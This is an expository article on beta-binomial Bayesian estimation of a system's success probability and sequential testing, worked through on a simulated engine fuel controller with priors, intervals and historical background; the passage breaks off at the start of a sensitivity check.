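# Beta-binomial estimates of a system's success probability, and when to stop testing

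## Stating the requirement and setting up the trials

Beta-binomial estimation is a statistical method for judging, from repeated runs, whether a system that varies by chance succeeds often enough. The tester counts the successes and failures and combines them with a starting opinion about the system's reliability to get the probability that its true success rate reaches a required level. The tester can recalculate this probability after every run, and can stop as soon as it is high enough to accept the system or low enough to reject it. The method draws on statistics, software reliability and model checking, the branch of computer science that verifies systems against formally written properties.

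Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke (2013), in *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification*, studied a computer model of a gasoline engine's fuel controller. The controller reads several sensors and adjusts the fuel flow to keep the ratio of air to fuel near 14.6. If one sensor fails, the controller compensates with extra fuel. If two or more fail together, it shuts the engine down because it can no longer maintain the ratio. The researchers made three of the sensors (exhaust oxygen, engine speed and manifold pressure) fail at random moments, for one second each time. Suppose the requirement is that fuel keeps flowing in at least 90% of runs.

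### From a run to a pass or a failure

"Keep flowing" is too vague to score, so Zuliani and colleagues wrote it as a property with time limits. A run fails if, at some point within 100 seconds, the fuel flow drops to zero and stays there for one full second. Every other run passes, even if the flow stops for half a second or the engine gets a poor mixture throughout. A tester who cares about those problems has to write them into the property before the first run, because the pass and fail counts won't show them.

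With these time limits, 101 simulated seconds are enough to settle the verdict, because the fuel could stop at the hundredth second and stay off for one more. Zuliani and colleagues prove more generally that, for any property in their language, adding up the nested time limits gives a run length that is always enough. A property such as "the fuel always comes back eventually" has no such length, so a tester watching a dead engine could never be sure that the run had failed.

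Each scored run is a **trial**, which ends in a success or a failure. The **success probability**, $p$, is the chance that a single trial succeeds. Its value is unknown, but a single value must exist. It does in the fuel model, because the throttle follows a fixed repeating pattern and the nominal engine speed never changes, so only chance makes runs differ. If a driver could work the throttle at will, each way of driving would have its own $p$, and there would be no single success probability to estimate. Legay and Delahaye (2010) warn in *Statistical Model Checking* that simulation cannot handle a system that mixes chance with free choices.

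Even when $p$ exists, it depends on the conditions the system runs under. Zuliani and colleagues estimated $p$ for the same controller at about 0.36 when the three sensors failed every 3, 7 and 8 seconds on average, and at above 0.99 when each failed every 30 seconds on average. A verdict on the simulated controller therefore applies to a real engine only as far as the assumed fault rates and the rest of the model are right.

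A tester also has to count every simulated run that starts, including those that advance very slowly. If slow runs fail more or less often than fast ones, discarding them changes the success rate that the tester is measuring.

### Why the requirement is a claim about p

The **required level**, $\theta$, is the smallest value of $p$ at which the system counts as good enough, so the requirement is $p \geq \theta$. In the engine case, $\theta = 0.9$. This 90% refers to the underlying chance of success, not the proportion of successes in a batch of runs. Neither eight nor nine successes in ten runs would establish whether $p$ is at least 0.9.

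A claim of this kind suits any system that isn't expected to succeed every time. The fuel controller, for example, is designed to shut the engine down when two sensors fail together, so it could not meet a requirement to succeed in every run. Engineers often state such requirements as a limit on failure. Requiring the chance of a bad fuel mixture to be below 0.001 is the same as requiring a success probability above 0.999. It makes no practical difference whether a requirement says "at least 0.9" or "more than 0.9", since no finite number of runs can distinguish the two.

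In ordinary model checking, one counterexample refutes a property. Here, one run in which fuel stops flowing refutes the requirement only if $\theta = 1$, because the requirement limits the total probability of such runs. A controller with $p = 0.95$, comfortably better than required, fails at least once in 20 runs about 64% of the time, because $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$. Successes can also mislead. A controller with $p = 0.8$, which is not good enough, passes five runs in a row about a third of the time. When $\theta < 1$, a single failure is therefore weak evidence against the system, and its weight depends on how many successes were also observed.

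### Counts, likelihood, prior and posterior

After some number of trials the tester has $s$ successes and $f$ failures, with $n = s + f$. If the trials are independent and all share the same $p$, the number of successes follows the **binomial distribution**:

$$\Pr(s \text{ successes in } n \text{ trials}) = \binom{n}{s}\, p^{s} (1-p)^{f}.$$

The factor $\binom{n}{s}$ is the number of orders in which $s$ successes can fall among $n$ trials. The rest is the chance of any one such order.

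Suppose 17 of 20 runs succeed. The formula gives that result a probability of 0.19 if $p = 0.9$, 0.24 if $p = 0.85$ and 0.07 if $p = 0.7$. When the data are fixed and $p$ varies, the formula is called the **likelihood**. It ranks values of $p$ by how probable they make the result. It is not yet a probability for $p$, and the three numbers need not add up to one.

To get from the likelihood to a probability for $p$, the tester needs a **prior**: a probability distribution over the possible values of $p$, chosen before the trials. It may record experience with similar systems. It may also be flat, giving equal weight to every value between 0 and 1. Write $g(p)$ for its density. Bayes' theorem then gives the **posterior**, the distribution over $p$ after the trials:

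$$\text{posterior density at } p = \frac{p^{s}(1-p)^{f}\, g(p)}{\int_0^1 u^{s}(1-u)^{f}\, g(u)\, du}.$$

The numerator is the prior times the likelihood, and the denominator rescales the result so that the total probability is one. The factor $\binom{n}{s}$ appears in both and cancels. When the prior is a Beta distribution, the posterior is too, and the integral can be written down directly.

The tester wants the posterior probability that $p \geq \theta$, which is the area under the posterior curve to the right of $\theta$. For 17 successes in 20 runs with a flat prior and $\theta = 0.9$, it is about 0.15. The controller probably falls short of the requirement, but 20 runs are far from enough to be sure.

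### Two meanings of "95%"

Testers often report an interval for $p$ as well as a verdict, and two kinds of interval are easy to confuse. With a flat prior, 17 successes in 20 trials give a 95% **credible interval** from 0.64 to 0.95. Given these data and this prior, the probability that $p$ lies in that range is 95%. A different prior would give a different range. The standard exact 95% **confidence interval** for the same data runs from 0.62 to 0.97, but its 95% describes the procedure. If many testers each ran 20 trials and calculated an interval this way, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true $p$, whatever its value. This doesn't give the probability that $p$ lies between 0.62 and 0.97.

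Someone deciding whether to ship this controller probably wants the credible interval. Someone who relies on hundreds of test reports and distrusts the priors behind them has good reason to prefer the confidence interval. The two intervals converge as the number of trials grows, and with weak priors they are usually close even for small samples. A strong prior that is wrong can make them very different. Papers sometimes mix up the terms. Zuliani and colleagues, for example, explain the difference clearly but elsewhere in the same paper call their own Bayesian interval a confidence interval.

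A test can make two kinds of error. **False acceptance** means accepting a system whose $p$ is below $\theta$, and **false rejection** means rejecting one whose $p$ is at or above $\theta$. Statisticians usually call these Type I and Type II errors, but which is which depends on the tester's default hypothesis. Zuliani and colleagues take "the requirement holds" as the default, so their Type I error is a false rejection. If a tester instead presumes that a system is inadequate until it proves otherwise, the Type I error is a false acceptance.

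A test's false rejection rate is normally the probability that it rejects a system, given that the system is good. This differs from the probability that a system is good, given that the test rejected it. Suppose 900 of 1,000 controllers meet the requirement, and a test has both error rates at 5%. On average, it wrongly rejects 45 of the good controllers and rightly rejects 95 of the bad ones, so 32% of the 140 rejections are mistakes. *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (Younes and Simmons, 2002) first defines its error bounds in the usual way, but a page later it states the guarantee as a bound on the probability that the requirement holds, given that the test rejected it. Wald's method, which the paper uses, provides only the first kind of bound.

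### Fixing the number of trials, or stopping early

The simplest plan fixes the number of trials in advance. For example, the tester might run the controller 100 times and accept it if at least 93 runs succeed. If 8 of the first 20 runs fail, the controller can no longer reach 93 successes, but the plan still requires the remaining 80 runs.

A **sequential test** removes this waste and can stop earlier than arithmetic alone would allow. After each trial, the tester looks at the counts so far and either accepts, rejects, or declares the matter undecided and runs another trial. The number of trials is therefore random. Tests of very good and very bad systems tend to finish quickly, while a test of a system with $p$ close to $\theta$ can take a long time. If the budget runs out first, "undecided" is an acceptable final answer.

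Testers care about this because trials take far longer than calculations. In the longest of the fuel-controller tests, 1,626 simulated runs took 3,995 seconds on a desktop computer, and the statistics accounted for about one of those seconds. Trials on physical hardware also use up the hardware. There is no saving when the runs already exist and nobody can produce more, as with a log from a system that is no longer available. The tester then has a fixed $n$.

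### Where the method comes from

The central calculation appears in *An Essay towards Solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, which Richard Price found among the papers of his late friend Thomas Bayes. The Royal Society heard the essay on 23 December 1763. Given how many times an unknown event had happened and failed, Bayes asked for the chance that its probability lay "between any two degrees of probability that can be named". In modern terms, he used a flat prior to calculate the posterior probability of an interval. The essay illustrates this with a lottery. After ten blanks and one prize, there is only about a 7.7% chance that the whole lottery has between nine and eleven blanks for every prize. After 10,000 blanks and 1,000 prizes, the chance is more than 99%.

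Methods for stopping tests early came from industry and war. In 1929 Dodge and Romig devised inspection schemes for manufactured goods that took a second sample only when the first was inconclusive, and the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis* treats these schemes as an important precursor. The general theory grew out of an objection to how the US Navy compared two projectile designs during the Second World War. The Navy fired them in pairs, and the standard advice was to fix a number of firings, say 1,000, and call a design superior if it won more than 53% of them. According to Milton Friedman's account, reproduced in Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, Captain Garret Schuyler objected that a seasoned ordnance officer would often see the answer after a few hundred rounds.

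Friedman and W. Allen Wallis, then at the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, worked on the problem, decided that it was beyond their mathematics and took it to their colleague Abraham Wald. *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (Conversable Economist, 2020) quotes Wallis's recollection of what followed. Wald was noncommittal at the first meeting. The next day he phoned to say that the idea was logical, but that he expected sequential tests to be less powerful than existing ones. A day later he phoned again to say that such tests existed, that they were more powerful, and that he could explain how to make them. He published his book *Sequential Analysis* in 1947.

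Researchers in model checking took up Wald's idea much later. They usually calculated $p$ numerically from a complete description of the system, which works for up to roughly 100 million states. Many real systems are far larger, and some have no usable description. In 2002, Younes and Simmons proposed simulating the system instead, scoring each run as a pass or a failure, and applying Wald's test to the scores. This method requires only a way to generate runs, but its verdict can be wrong, with a probability that the tester chooses in advance.

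Wald's test compares two single values of $p$, so Younes and Simmons had to place one a little above $\theta$ and the other a little below, and accept either verdict for a system in between. In *A Bayesian Approach to Model Checking Biological Systems* (2009), Jha, Clarke and colleagues removed this gap. They put a prior on $p$ and, after every run, compared the evidence that $p$ lies anywhere above $\theta$ with the evidence that it lies anywhere below. This was the first Bayesian sequential test in statistical model checking. They applied it to models of the chemistry of living cells, which can be slow to simulate, and reported that it usually needed fewer simulations than Wald's test. Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke, who had all worked on the 2009 paper, later applied the test to the fuel controller.

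## Updating the estimate with each result

Bayes' theorem gives a posterior for any prior, but the integral in its denominator changes with every trial. With a Beta prior, the tester doesn't have to compute that integral each time. The tester keeps the distribution's two parameters and adds one to the first after a success or to the second after a failure.

### The Beta density and the update

The Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, both positive, has the density

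$$g(p) = \frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}, \qquad B(\alpha,\beta)=\int_0^1 t^{\alpha-1}(1-t)^{\beta-1}\,dt.$$

The constant $B(\alpha,\beta)$, the Beta function, makes the area under the curve equal to one. For whole-number $\alpha$ and $\beta$, it equals $(\alpha-1)!\,(\beta-1)!/(\alpha+\beta-1)!$. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, and its curve is flat. Raising $\alpha$ moves probability towards 1, raising $\beta$ moves it towards 0, and raising both makes the curve narrower.

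Now multiply this prior by the likelihood of $s$ successes and $f$ failures. The powers add:

$$p^{s}(1-p)^{f}\times p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1} = p^{\alpha+s-1}(1-p)^{\beta+f-1}.$$

The prior's constant $1/B(\alpha,\beta)$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' theorem and cancels. What remains in the denominator is the integral of the right-hand side from 0 to 1, which is $B(\alpha+s,\beta+f)$ by definition. The posterior density is therefore

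$$\frac{p^{\alpha+s-1}(1-p)^{\beta+f-1}}{B(\alpha+s,\beta+f)},$$

and this is the density of Beta($\alpha+s$, $\beta+f$). Statisticians call a prior **conjugate** when the posterior stays in the same family like this.

Suppose the fuel controller, which has to keep fuel flowing in at least 90% of runs, succeeds in 18 runs out of 20. A tester who started from the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), now has the posterior Beta(19, 3).

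The tester could also have updated after every run. A success turns Beta($\alpha$, $\beta$) into Beta($\alpha+1$, $\beta$), a failure turns it into Beta($\alpha$, $\beta+1$), and each posterior serves as the prior for the next run. After 18 successes and two failures, the tester again has Beta(19, 3). So the tester can use Monday's posterior as Tuesday's prior without going back to the individual runs.

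The order of the results doesn't matter either, because every order with the same number of successes and failures is equally probable. The table shows how the probability that $p \geq 0.9$ changes over two orderings of the same 20 runs.

| After run | Failures at runs 7 and 15 | Failures at runs 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.001 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
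| 14 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 15 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The two columns agree from run 15 onwards, when both versions contain 13 successes and two failures. Before that they differ widely, which matters to a tester who might stop early. The first column also shows roughly how much more a failure counts than a success when $\theta = 0.9$. The failure at run 7 cuts the probability from 0.52 to 0.19, and the controller would need ten straight successes to get back above 0.52.

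Ignoring the order of the results is safe only if the runs are alike. If the last two runs both failed, the hardware might be wearing out, and the counts alone would not show it.

### The posterior mean and its spread

The mean of Beta($a$, $b$) is $B(a+1,b)/B(a,b) = a/(a+b)$, so the **posterior mean** of $p$ is

$$\hat p = \frac{s+\alpha}{n+\alpha+\beta},$$

and the posterior variance is

$$\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n+\alpha+\beta+1}.$$

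For 18 successes in 20 runs with a uniform prior, the mean is $19/22 \approx 0.864$ and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 0.072. The mean is a weighted average of the observed rate and the prior mean:

$$\hat p = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\cdot\frac{s}{n} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

Here the observed rate of 0.9 gets a weight of 20/22 and the prior mean of 0.5 gets 2/22. For the posterior mean, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ act like counts of earlier successes and failures, and the uniform prior counts as one of each. The peak of the posterior, however, is at $(\alpha+s-1)/(\alpha+\beta+n-2)$, which is exactly $s/n$ for a uniform prior, so the uniform prior doesn't affect the peak.

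As Zuliani and colleagues note, the posterior mean has the smallest expected squared error of any estimate, but it is biased. If the true $p$ were 0.9 and many testers each ran 20 trials with a uniform prior, their estimates would average 0.864. The bias shrinks as $n$ grows. They demonstrated the estimator by replacing the simulator with a coin whose true success probability was 0.84. After 1,000 tosses and 860 successes, a uniform prior gives a posterior mean of 0.859 with a standard deviation of 0.011. After 5,000 tosses the mean was 0.846 and the standard deviation 0.005. When the run ended, at 14,775 tosses, they were 0.837 and 0.003. Halving the standard deviation takes roughly four times as many trials.

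Since the posterior is a whole curve, a tester can plot it. *WarmPrior* (2026), a paper on control policies for robots, plots the posterior Beta($s+1$, $f+1$) for each combination of method and task, using 600 trials. It warns that these trials come from three separately trained policies, with 200 trials each, so the curve describes their pooled success rate and doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

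### Forecasting the next trials

The posterior mean has a second meaning. If $p$ were known, the next trial would succeed with probability $p$. Since it isn't, the tester averages $p$ over the posterior, and that average is $\hat p$. With a uniform prior the chance that the next trial succeeds is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

This is the **rule of succession**, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century. In his famous example, someone who knows only that the sun has risen every day for 5,000 years should give odds of about 1.8 million to one that it will rise tomorrow. Laplace added that the odds are far greater for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons. Similarly, a tester who knows something about how the system works should use a different prior.

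After an unbroken run of $n$ successes, the posterior is Beta($n+1$, 1). *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025), a paper on inductive reasoning, points out that its mean, $(n+1)/(n+2)$, approaches one without reaching it, and suggests that a normal approximation is often adequate here when $n$ is large. That seems wrong for unbroken runs, because the density of Beta($n+1$, 1) rises all the way to $p=1$ and so is never bell-shaped, however large $n$ gets. After 1,000 successes and no failures, the exact posterior gives a 2.5% chance that the failure probability exceeds 0.0037. The approximation puts that threshold at 0.0030, which is too optimistic.

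To forecast $m$ further trials, the tester averages the binomial formula over the posterior. The integral is the same kind as before, and the result is the **beta-binomial distribution**:

$$\Pr(k \text{ successes in the next } m) = \binom{m}{k}\,\frac{B(\alpha+s+k,\;\beta+f+m-k)}{B(\alpha+s,\;\beta+f)}.$$

With a uniform prior and no data, this gives every count from 0 to $m$ the same probability, $1/(m+1)$. After 18 successes in 20, the expected number of successes in the next ten runs is 8.6. The chance that all ten succeed is

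$$\frac{19}{22}\times\frac{20}{23}\times\cdots\times\frac{28}{31} \approx 0.296.$$

Each factor is the rule of succession applied one run later, so the factors rise as the imagined successes accumulate.

A tempting shortcut is to put $p = 0.864$ into the ordinary binomial formula. This gives the same expected count but only a 0.231 chance of ten successes. It also gives a 3.7% chance of six or fewer successes, where the beta-binomial gives 6.7%. The shortcut treats $p$ as known, so it understates the chance of both very good and very bad batches. (The beta-binomial also describes groups of trials whose success probabilities really do differ, which is a separate use.)

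### The probability of meeting the requirement

With a Beta posterior, the probability that the controller meets the requirement is

$$\Pr(p\geq\theta) = 1 - I_\theta(\alpha+s,\;\beta+f).$$

Here $I_x(a,b)$ is the **regularized incomplete beta function**, the area under the Beta($a$, $b$) curve from 0 to $x$. Standard software computes it accurately. In the statistics language R, for example, `1 - pbeta(0.9, 19, 3)` gives 0.352 for the controller.

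With a uniform prior there is a way to check this by hand:

$$\Pr(p\geq\theta) = \Pr(\text{at most } s \text{ successes in } n+1 \text{ trials of probability } \theta).$$

To prove it, scatter $n+1$ points independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and look at the position of the $(s+1)$th smallest. For that point to fall very close to $x$, one of the $n+1$ points must land there, $s$ of the other $n$ must land below $x$, and the remaining $n-s=f$ must land above it. The density of its position is therefore

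$$(n+1)\binom{n}{s}x^{s}(1-x)^{f} = \frac{(n+1)!}{s!\,f!}\,x^{s}(1-x)^{f}.$$

The factor in front is $1/B(s+1,f+1)$, so this is the density of Beta($s+1$, $f+1$), the posterior under a uniform prior. So the probability that $p \geq \theta$ equals the probability that the $(s+1)$th smallest point lies at or above $\theta$. This happens exactly when at most $s$ of the $n+1$ points fall below $\theta$. Each point falls below $\theta$ with probability $\theta$, independently of the others, so the number of points below $\theta$ is binomial with $n+1$ trials.

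For the controller, the question becomes how likely it is that 21 trials with success probability 0.9 produce 18 successes or fewer. It's easier to add up the other cases:

- 21 successes: $0.9^{21} \approx 0.109$
- 20 successes: $21 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^{20} \approx 0.255$
- 19 successes: $210 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9^{19} \approx 0.284$

These add up to 0.648, which leaves 0.352. The extra trial is easy to forget, and using 20 trials instead of 21 would give 0.608 rather than 0.352.

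The identity extends to any prior with whole-number parameters. The number of trials becomes $n+\alpha+\beta-1$, and the limit on successes becomes $s+\alpha-1$. Pagurova, in *Incomplete beta-function*, gives the general formula along with a recurrence that suits a tester who wants a full table. Write $Q(s,f)$ for the probability that $p\geq\theta$ after $s$ successes and $f$ failures, with a uniform prior. Then, when there is at least one of each,

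$$Q(s,f) = \theta\,Q(s-1,f) + (1-\theta)\,Q(s,f-1).$$

For example, $Q(18,2) = 0.9\times 0.323 + 0.1\times 0.608 \approx 0.352$. At the edges of the table, $Q$ is $1-\theta^{n+1}$ after $n$ successes and no failures, and $(1-\theta)^{n+1}$ after $n$ failures and no successes.

### Why 18 out of 20 is not enough

The controller succeeded in exactly 90% of its runs, but the probability that it meets a 90% requirement is 0.35, lower than the roughly 0.5 one might expect.

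Part of the reason is that the likelihood, which peaks at 0.9, falls away unevenly on the two sides. A controller with $p = 0.8$ is nearly half as likely to produce 18 successes in 20 as one with $p = 0.9$, while a controller with $p = 1$ cannot produce that result because it never fails. Values of $p$ well below 0.9 stay plausible, and the values above it span only 0.1. The posterior therefore has a long left tail. Its mean is 0.864 and its median (the value with half the probability on each side) is about 0.875, so most of its area lies below the peak.

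The prior pulls in the same direction. A uniform prior gives only a 10% chance to values of 0.9 or more, and the 20 runs raised that to 35%. The runs were therefore evidence that the controller meets the requirement. A tester with good reason to expect a reliable controller would choose a different prior and get a higher probability.

More data at the same rate removes the lopsidedness, but it doesn't settle the question:

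| Result | Posterior mean | Probability that $p \geq 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 0.864 | 0.35 |
| 180 of 200 | 0.896 | 0.45 |
| 1,800 of 2,000 | 0.900 | 0.48 |

If a system keeps scoring exactly at the required level $\theta$, the probability that its true success rate exceeds $\theta$ approaches a half, and the tester never gets a confident answer either way. That requires an observed rate well above or below $\theta$, and with few trials even a perfect score may not be far enough above it. With a uniform prior, 19 successes in 20 give a probability of 0.64 and 20 out of 20 give 0.89, so 20 runs cannot show that the system meets $\theta$ at a credible level of 0.95.

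### Bounds and intervals

The tester can also fix a probability and use the same posterior to find the values of $p$ that go with it. The simplest result is a **one-sided bound**. The 5% point of Beta(19, 3), the value with 5% of the area to its left, is 0.729, so $p$ is at least 0.729 with probability 95%. This is tied to the earlier calculation because the probability that $p\geq\theta$ is at least 95% exactly when the 95% lower bound is at or above $\theta$. Here the bound is far below 0.9, so the controller is far from acceptance at that level.

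An **equal-tailed interval** leaves out the same probability at each end. A 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile, which for the controller is 0.696 to 0.970.

A **highest-density interval** instead keeps the values of $p$ where the density is highest, which makes it the shortest interval with the required probability. For the controller it runs from 0.723 to 0.982. It is further to the right than the equal-tailed interval because it leaves out more of the long left tail. There is no formula for its endpoints, but *Sample Size Requirements for Calibrated Approximate Credible Intervals for Proportions*, a paper on clinical trials, points to an R package, HDInterval, that finds them from the Beta quantiles.

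The two kinds of interval differ most after an unbroken run. With 20 successes in 20 and a uniform prior, the equal-tailed interval is 0.839 to 0.999, which leaves out $p=1$ even though that value explains the data best. The highest-density interval, 0.867 to 1, makes more sense because it includes $p=1$. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, keep equal tails in general but move the upper limit to 1 in this case. They prefer equal tails partly because the highest-density interval is harder to compute and partly because they found that it contains the true $p$ less reliably over repeated tests.

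Equal-tailed intervals are also easier to convert to the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which some people prefer to $p$. Converting the endpoints gives an equal-tailed interval for the log-odds. The same conversion generally doesn't preserve a highest-density interval, because stretching the scale changes where the density is highest.

### Comparison with the Clopper-Pearson interval

The "exact" confidence interval in many test reports is the **Clopper-Pearson interval**, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Unlike the beta-binomial estimate, it does not use a prior. For 18 successes in 20 trials, its lower limit is the value of $p$ at which the probability of 18 *or more* successes is 2.5%, and its upper limit is the value at which the probability of 18 *or fewer* is 2.5%.

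Yet the limits are Beta quantiles. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, uses the binomial identity above in this form: the chance of $s$ or more successes in $n$ trials of probability $p$ is the area under the Beta($s$, $n-s+1$) curve from 0 to $p$. The lower limit is therefore the 2.5% point of Beta(18, 3), and by the same argument the upper limit is the 97.5% point of Beta(19, 2). A Bayesian with a uniform prior takes both points from Beta(19, 3).

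| 95% interval for 18 of 20 | Lower limit | Upper limit | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-density, uniform prior | 0.723 | 0.982 | 0.26 |
| Equal-tailed, Jeffreys prior | 0.716 | 0.979 | 0.26 |
| Equal-tailed, uniform prior | 0.696 | 0.970 | 0.27 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.683 | 0.988 | 0.30 |

(The Jeffreys prior is Beta(½, ½), a common alternative to the uniform. Its limits here come from the table in Brown and colleagues, which lists the mirror-image case of 2 successes in 20.)

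In effect, the Clopper-Pearson method computes each limit as if one run were missing. The lower limit is what a uniform prior would give after 17 successes and 2 failures, and the upper limit is what it would give after 18 successes and 1 failure. Dropping a success lowers the lower limit and dropping a failure raises the upper limit, so the equal-tailed interval from a uniform prior always lies inside the Clopper-Pearson interval. Brown and colleagues point out that the Jeffreys interval does too.

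The limits can also be read as Bayesian bounds, though no single prior gives both. The lower limit corresponds to Beta(0, 1), which isn't a proper distribution because the area under its density is infinite near $p=0$. A tester with that prior starts out practically certain that every run will fail. The upper limit for the controller corresponds to the opposite prior, Beta(1, 0), whose area is infinite near $p=1$. *Using Auxiliary Information to Improve Wildlife Disease Surveillance* interprets the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on an infection rate the same way. When none of the sampled animals is infected, the bound corresponds to a prior belief that every animal is infected, which the paper calls "curiously pessimistic".

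The pessimism comes from a confidence interval's guarantee, which has to hold *whatever* $p$ is. Because counts are whole numbers, no method can achieve exactly 95% coverage at every $p$, and this one errs on the wide side. Thulin shows that its average width exceeds that of the usual large-sample formula by about $1/n$, which is large at 20 trials (0.05) but negligible at 2,000 (0.0005). Brown and colleagues call the method "wastefully conservative" and recommend it only to people who insist on the guarantee, which, according to Thulin, includes some regulators.

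The large-sample formula also works poorly at this size. For 18 successes in 20 trials, its 95% interval runs from 0.77 to 1.03, even though a success probability can't exceed 1. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent trials follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against relying on it for tests of language models with fewer than a few hundred items, and describes Clopper-Pearson as an exact method for a single model's accuracy, though its intervals are often wider.

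## Choosing the prior

The figure of 0.35 for the fuel controller depends partly on the uniform prior. With the priors below, the same 18 successes in 20 runs give figures from 0.35 to 0.93. The difference matters to a tester who has only 20 runs, but one who can run thousands more trials can mostly ignore it.

### Uniform, Jeffreys and Haldane priors

The uniform prior, which testers often pick because it seems to favour nothing, counts more heavily against a system as the requirement gets stricter. It gives any range of values of $p$ a probability equal to the range's width. The prior probability of meeting the requirement is therefore 0.10 for $p \geq 0.9$, 0.01 for $p \geq 0.99$ and 0.001 for $p \geq 0.999$.

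Whether a prior is flat also depends on which quantity the tester chooses to measure. A tester interested in the chance that two consecutive runs succeed, $p^2$, might put a flat prior on $p^2$ instead of $p$. This is equivalent to a Beta(2, 1) prior on $p$, which gives $p \geq 0.9$ a probability of 0.19, compared with 0.10 under the uniform prior.

The **Jeffreys prior**, Beta(½, ½), removes this dependence on the choice of scale. Harold Jeffreys proposed making the density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how well a trial distinguishes neighbouring values of $p$. For a pass-or-fail trial the Fisher information is $1/(p(1-p))$, so the density is proportional to $p^{-1/2}(1-p)^{-1/2}$. The rule gives the same prior whether testers apply it to $p$, to $p^2$ or to the log-odds.

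This doesn't make it neutral about the requirement. The Jeffreys prior gives

$$\Pr(p \geq \theta) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{1-\theta},$$

which is 0.20 for $\theta = 0.9$ and 0.06 for $\theta = 0.99$. Its density rises steeply at both ends, so it also gives a probability of 0.20 to $p \leq 0.1$. That is a strange opinion to hold about a controller that engineers designed to work.

The **Haldane prior**, Beta(0, 0), goes further in the same direction. Its appeal is that the posterior mean is exactly the observed rate, $s/n$. But the area under its density is infinite, so it can't give a prior probability that the system meets a requirement, and the posterior Beta($s$, $f$) is proper only after at least one success and one failure. Replacing the zeros with tiny positive numbers doesn't help, because a single success then makes it almost certain that $p$ is practically 1. Reliable systems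 often produce no failures during a test, so the Haldane prior is unsuitable for testing them.

### Using earlier tests

A tester can put results from a similar system into the prior. Suppose an earlier version of the controller succeeded in 95 of 100 runs. Adding all 100 runs to a uniform prior gives Beta(96, 6), which puts the probability that $p \geq 0.9$ at 0.946 before the new version has run. Two successful runs of the new version would raise this probability above 0.95. After 18 successes in 20 runs, it would be 0.93.

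Using the earlier counts in full treats the two versions as the same system. A tester who doubts this can multiply those counts by a weight between 0 and 1, a method called a **power prior**. With a weight of 0.2, the 95 successes count as 19 and the 5 failures as 1, so the prior is Beta(20, 2). Under this prior, the probability that $p \geq 0.9$ is 0.64. The tester has to choose the weight by judging what changed between the versions.

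A fixed weight has the drawback that it stays the same even if the new results flatly contradict the old ones. A **mixture** of Beta distributions avoids this. The tester might give 80% weight to Beta(20, 2), in case the old tests are relevant, and 20% to Beta(1, 1), in case they aren't. After the trials, each component updates in the usual way, and its weight $w_i$ changes in proportion to how well it predicted the data:

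$$w_i' \propto w_i\,\frac{B(\alpha_i+s,\;\beta_i+f)}{B(\alpha_i,\;\beta_i)}.$$

If the new version succeeds in 18 of 20 runs, the weight on the old tests rises from 80% to 94%. If it succeeds in only 10, the weight drops to 6%, and the posterior mean is 0.51. With Beta(20, 2) alone, the mean would be 0.71, because the old results would still raise it. Zuliani and colleagues point out that a finite mixture of conjugate priors can approximate any prior well, so a tester can use mixtures of Betas for convenience without restricting which priors they can express.

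### Giving "meets" and "fails" equal weight

Another approach bases the prior on the requirement that $p \geq \theta$. The tester gives probability one half to $p \geq \theta$ and one half to $p < \theta$, and spreads each half evenly over its range. Zuliani and colleagues did this in their fuel-controller tests.

The effect is easiest to see in odds. Under the uniform prior, the prior odds that the controller meets a 90% requirement are 1 to 9. After 18 successes in 20, the posterior odds are 0.54 to 1, so the data have multiplied the odds by about 4.9. Some stopping rules use this multiplier, called the Bayes factor, in place of the posterior probability. If the prior odds are 1 to 1, the same data raise them to 4.9 to 1, a probability of 0.83.

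Giving equal odds to $p \geq \theta$ and $p < \theta$ is a strong claim when $\theta$ is high. For $\theta = 0.9$, the density is nine times as high just above 0.9 as just below it, though nothing about an engine changes at that point. The prior also depends on the requirement being tested. A tester who checks the controller against a 90% requirement gives $p \geq 0.99$ a probability of 0.05, but the same tester gives it 0.5 when checking against a 99% requirement.

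With equal weights and $\theta = 0.99$, 17 straight successes are enough for a posterior probability of 0.95 that $p \ge \theta$, whereas a uniform prior requires 298. But a system with $p = 0.95$, which fails five times as often as the requirement allows, has a 42% chance of completing 17 runs without a failure.

### Values with zero probability

A value of $p$ with zero prior probability keeps zero probability whatever the test results, because updating multiplies the prior by the likelihood. If a tester is convinced that the controller is good and spreads the prior evenly from 0.9 to 1, the probability that the controller meets a 90% requirement is 1, and would still be 1 after 50 failures in a row. Zuliani and colleagues give this as the exception to their general advice that evidence eventually overcomes a poor prior.

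Beta priors with positive parameters give some probability to every interval, so they can't rule out a range, but they can come close. Under Beta(95, 5), ten failures in 20 runs lower the mean only from 0.95 to 0.875.

Beta priors give zero probability to $p = 1$, so no number of successes can produce a positive probability that a system never fails. An assessor who thinks that a simple, thoroughly verified program may contain no faults needs to add a lump of probability at $p = 1$, which the first failure would remove.

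### Running a sensitivity check

Since no prior is neutral, the tester should find out whether the verdict depends on the choice. The procedure is to write down, before the trials, several priors that informed people could defend, including a sceptic's, and then to calculate the posterior probability under each. For the controller and $\theta = 0.9$, this gives:

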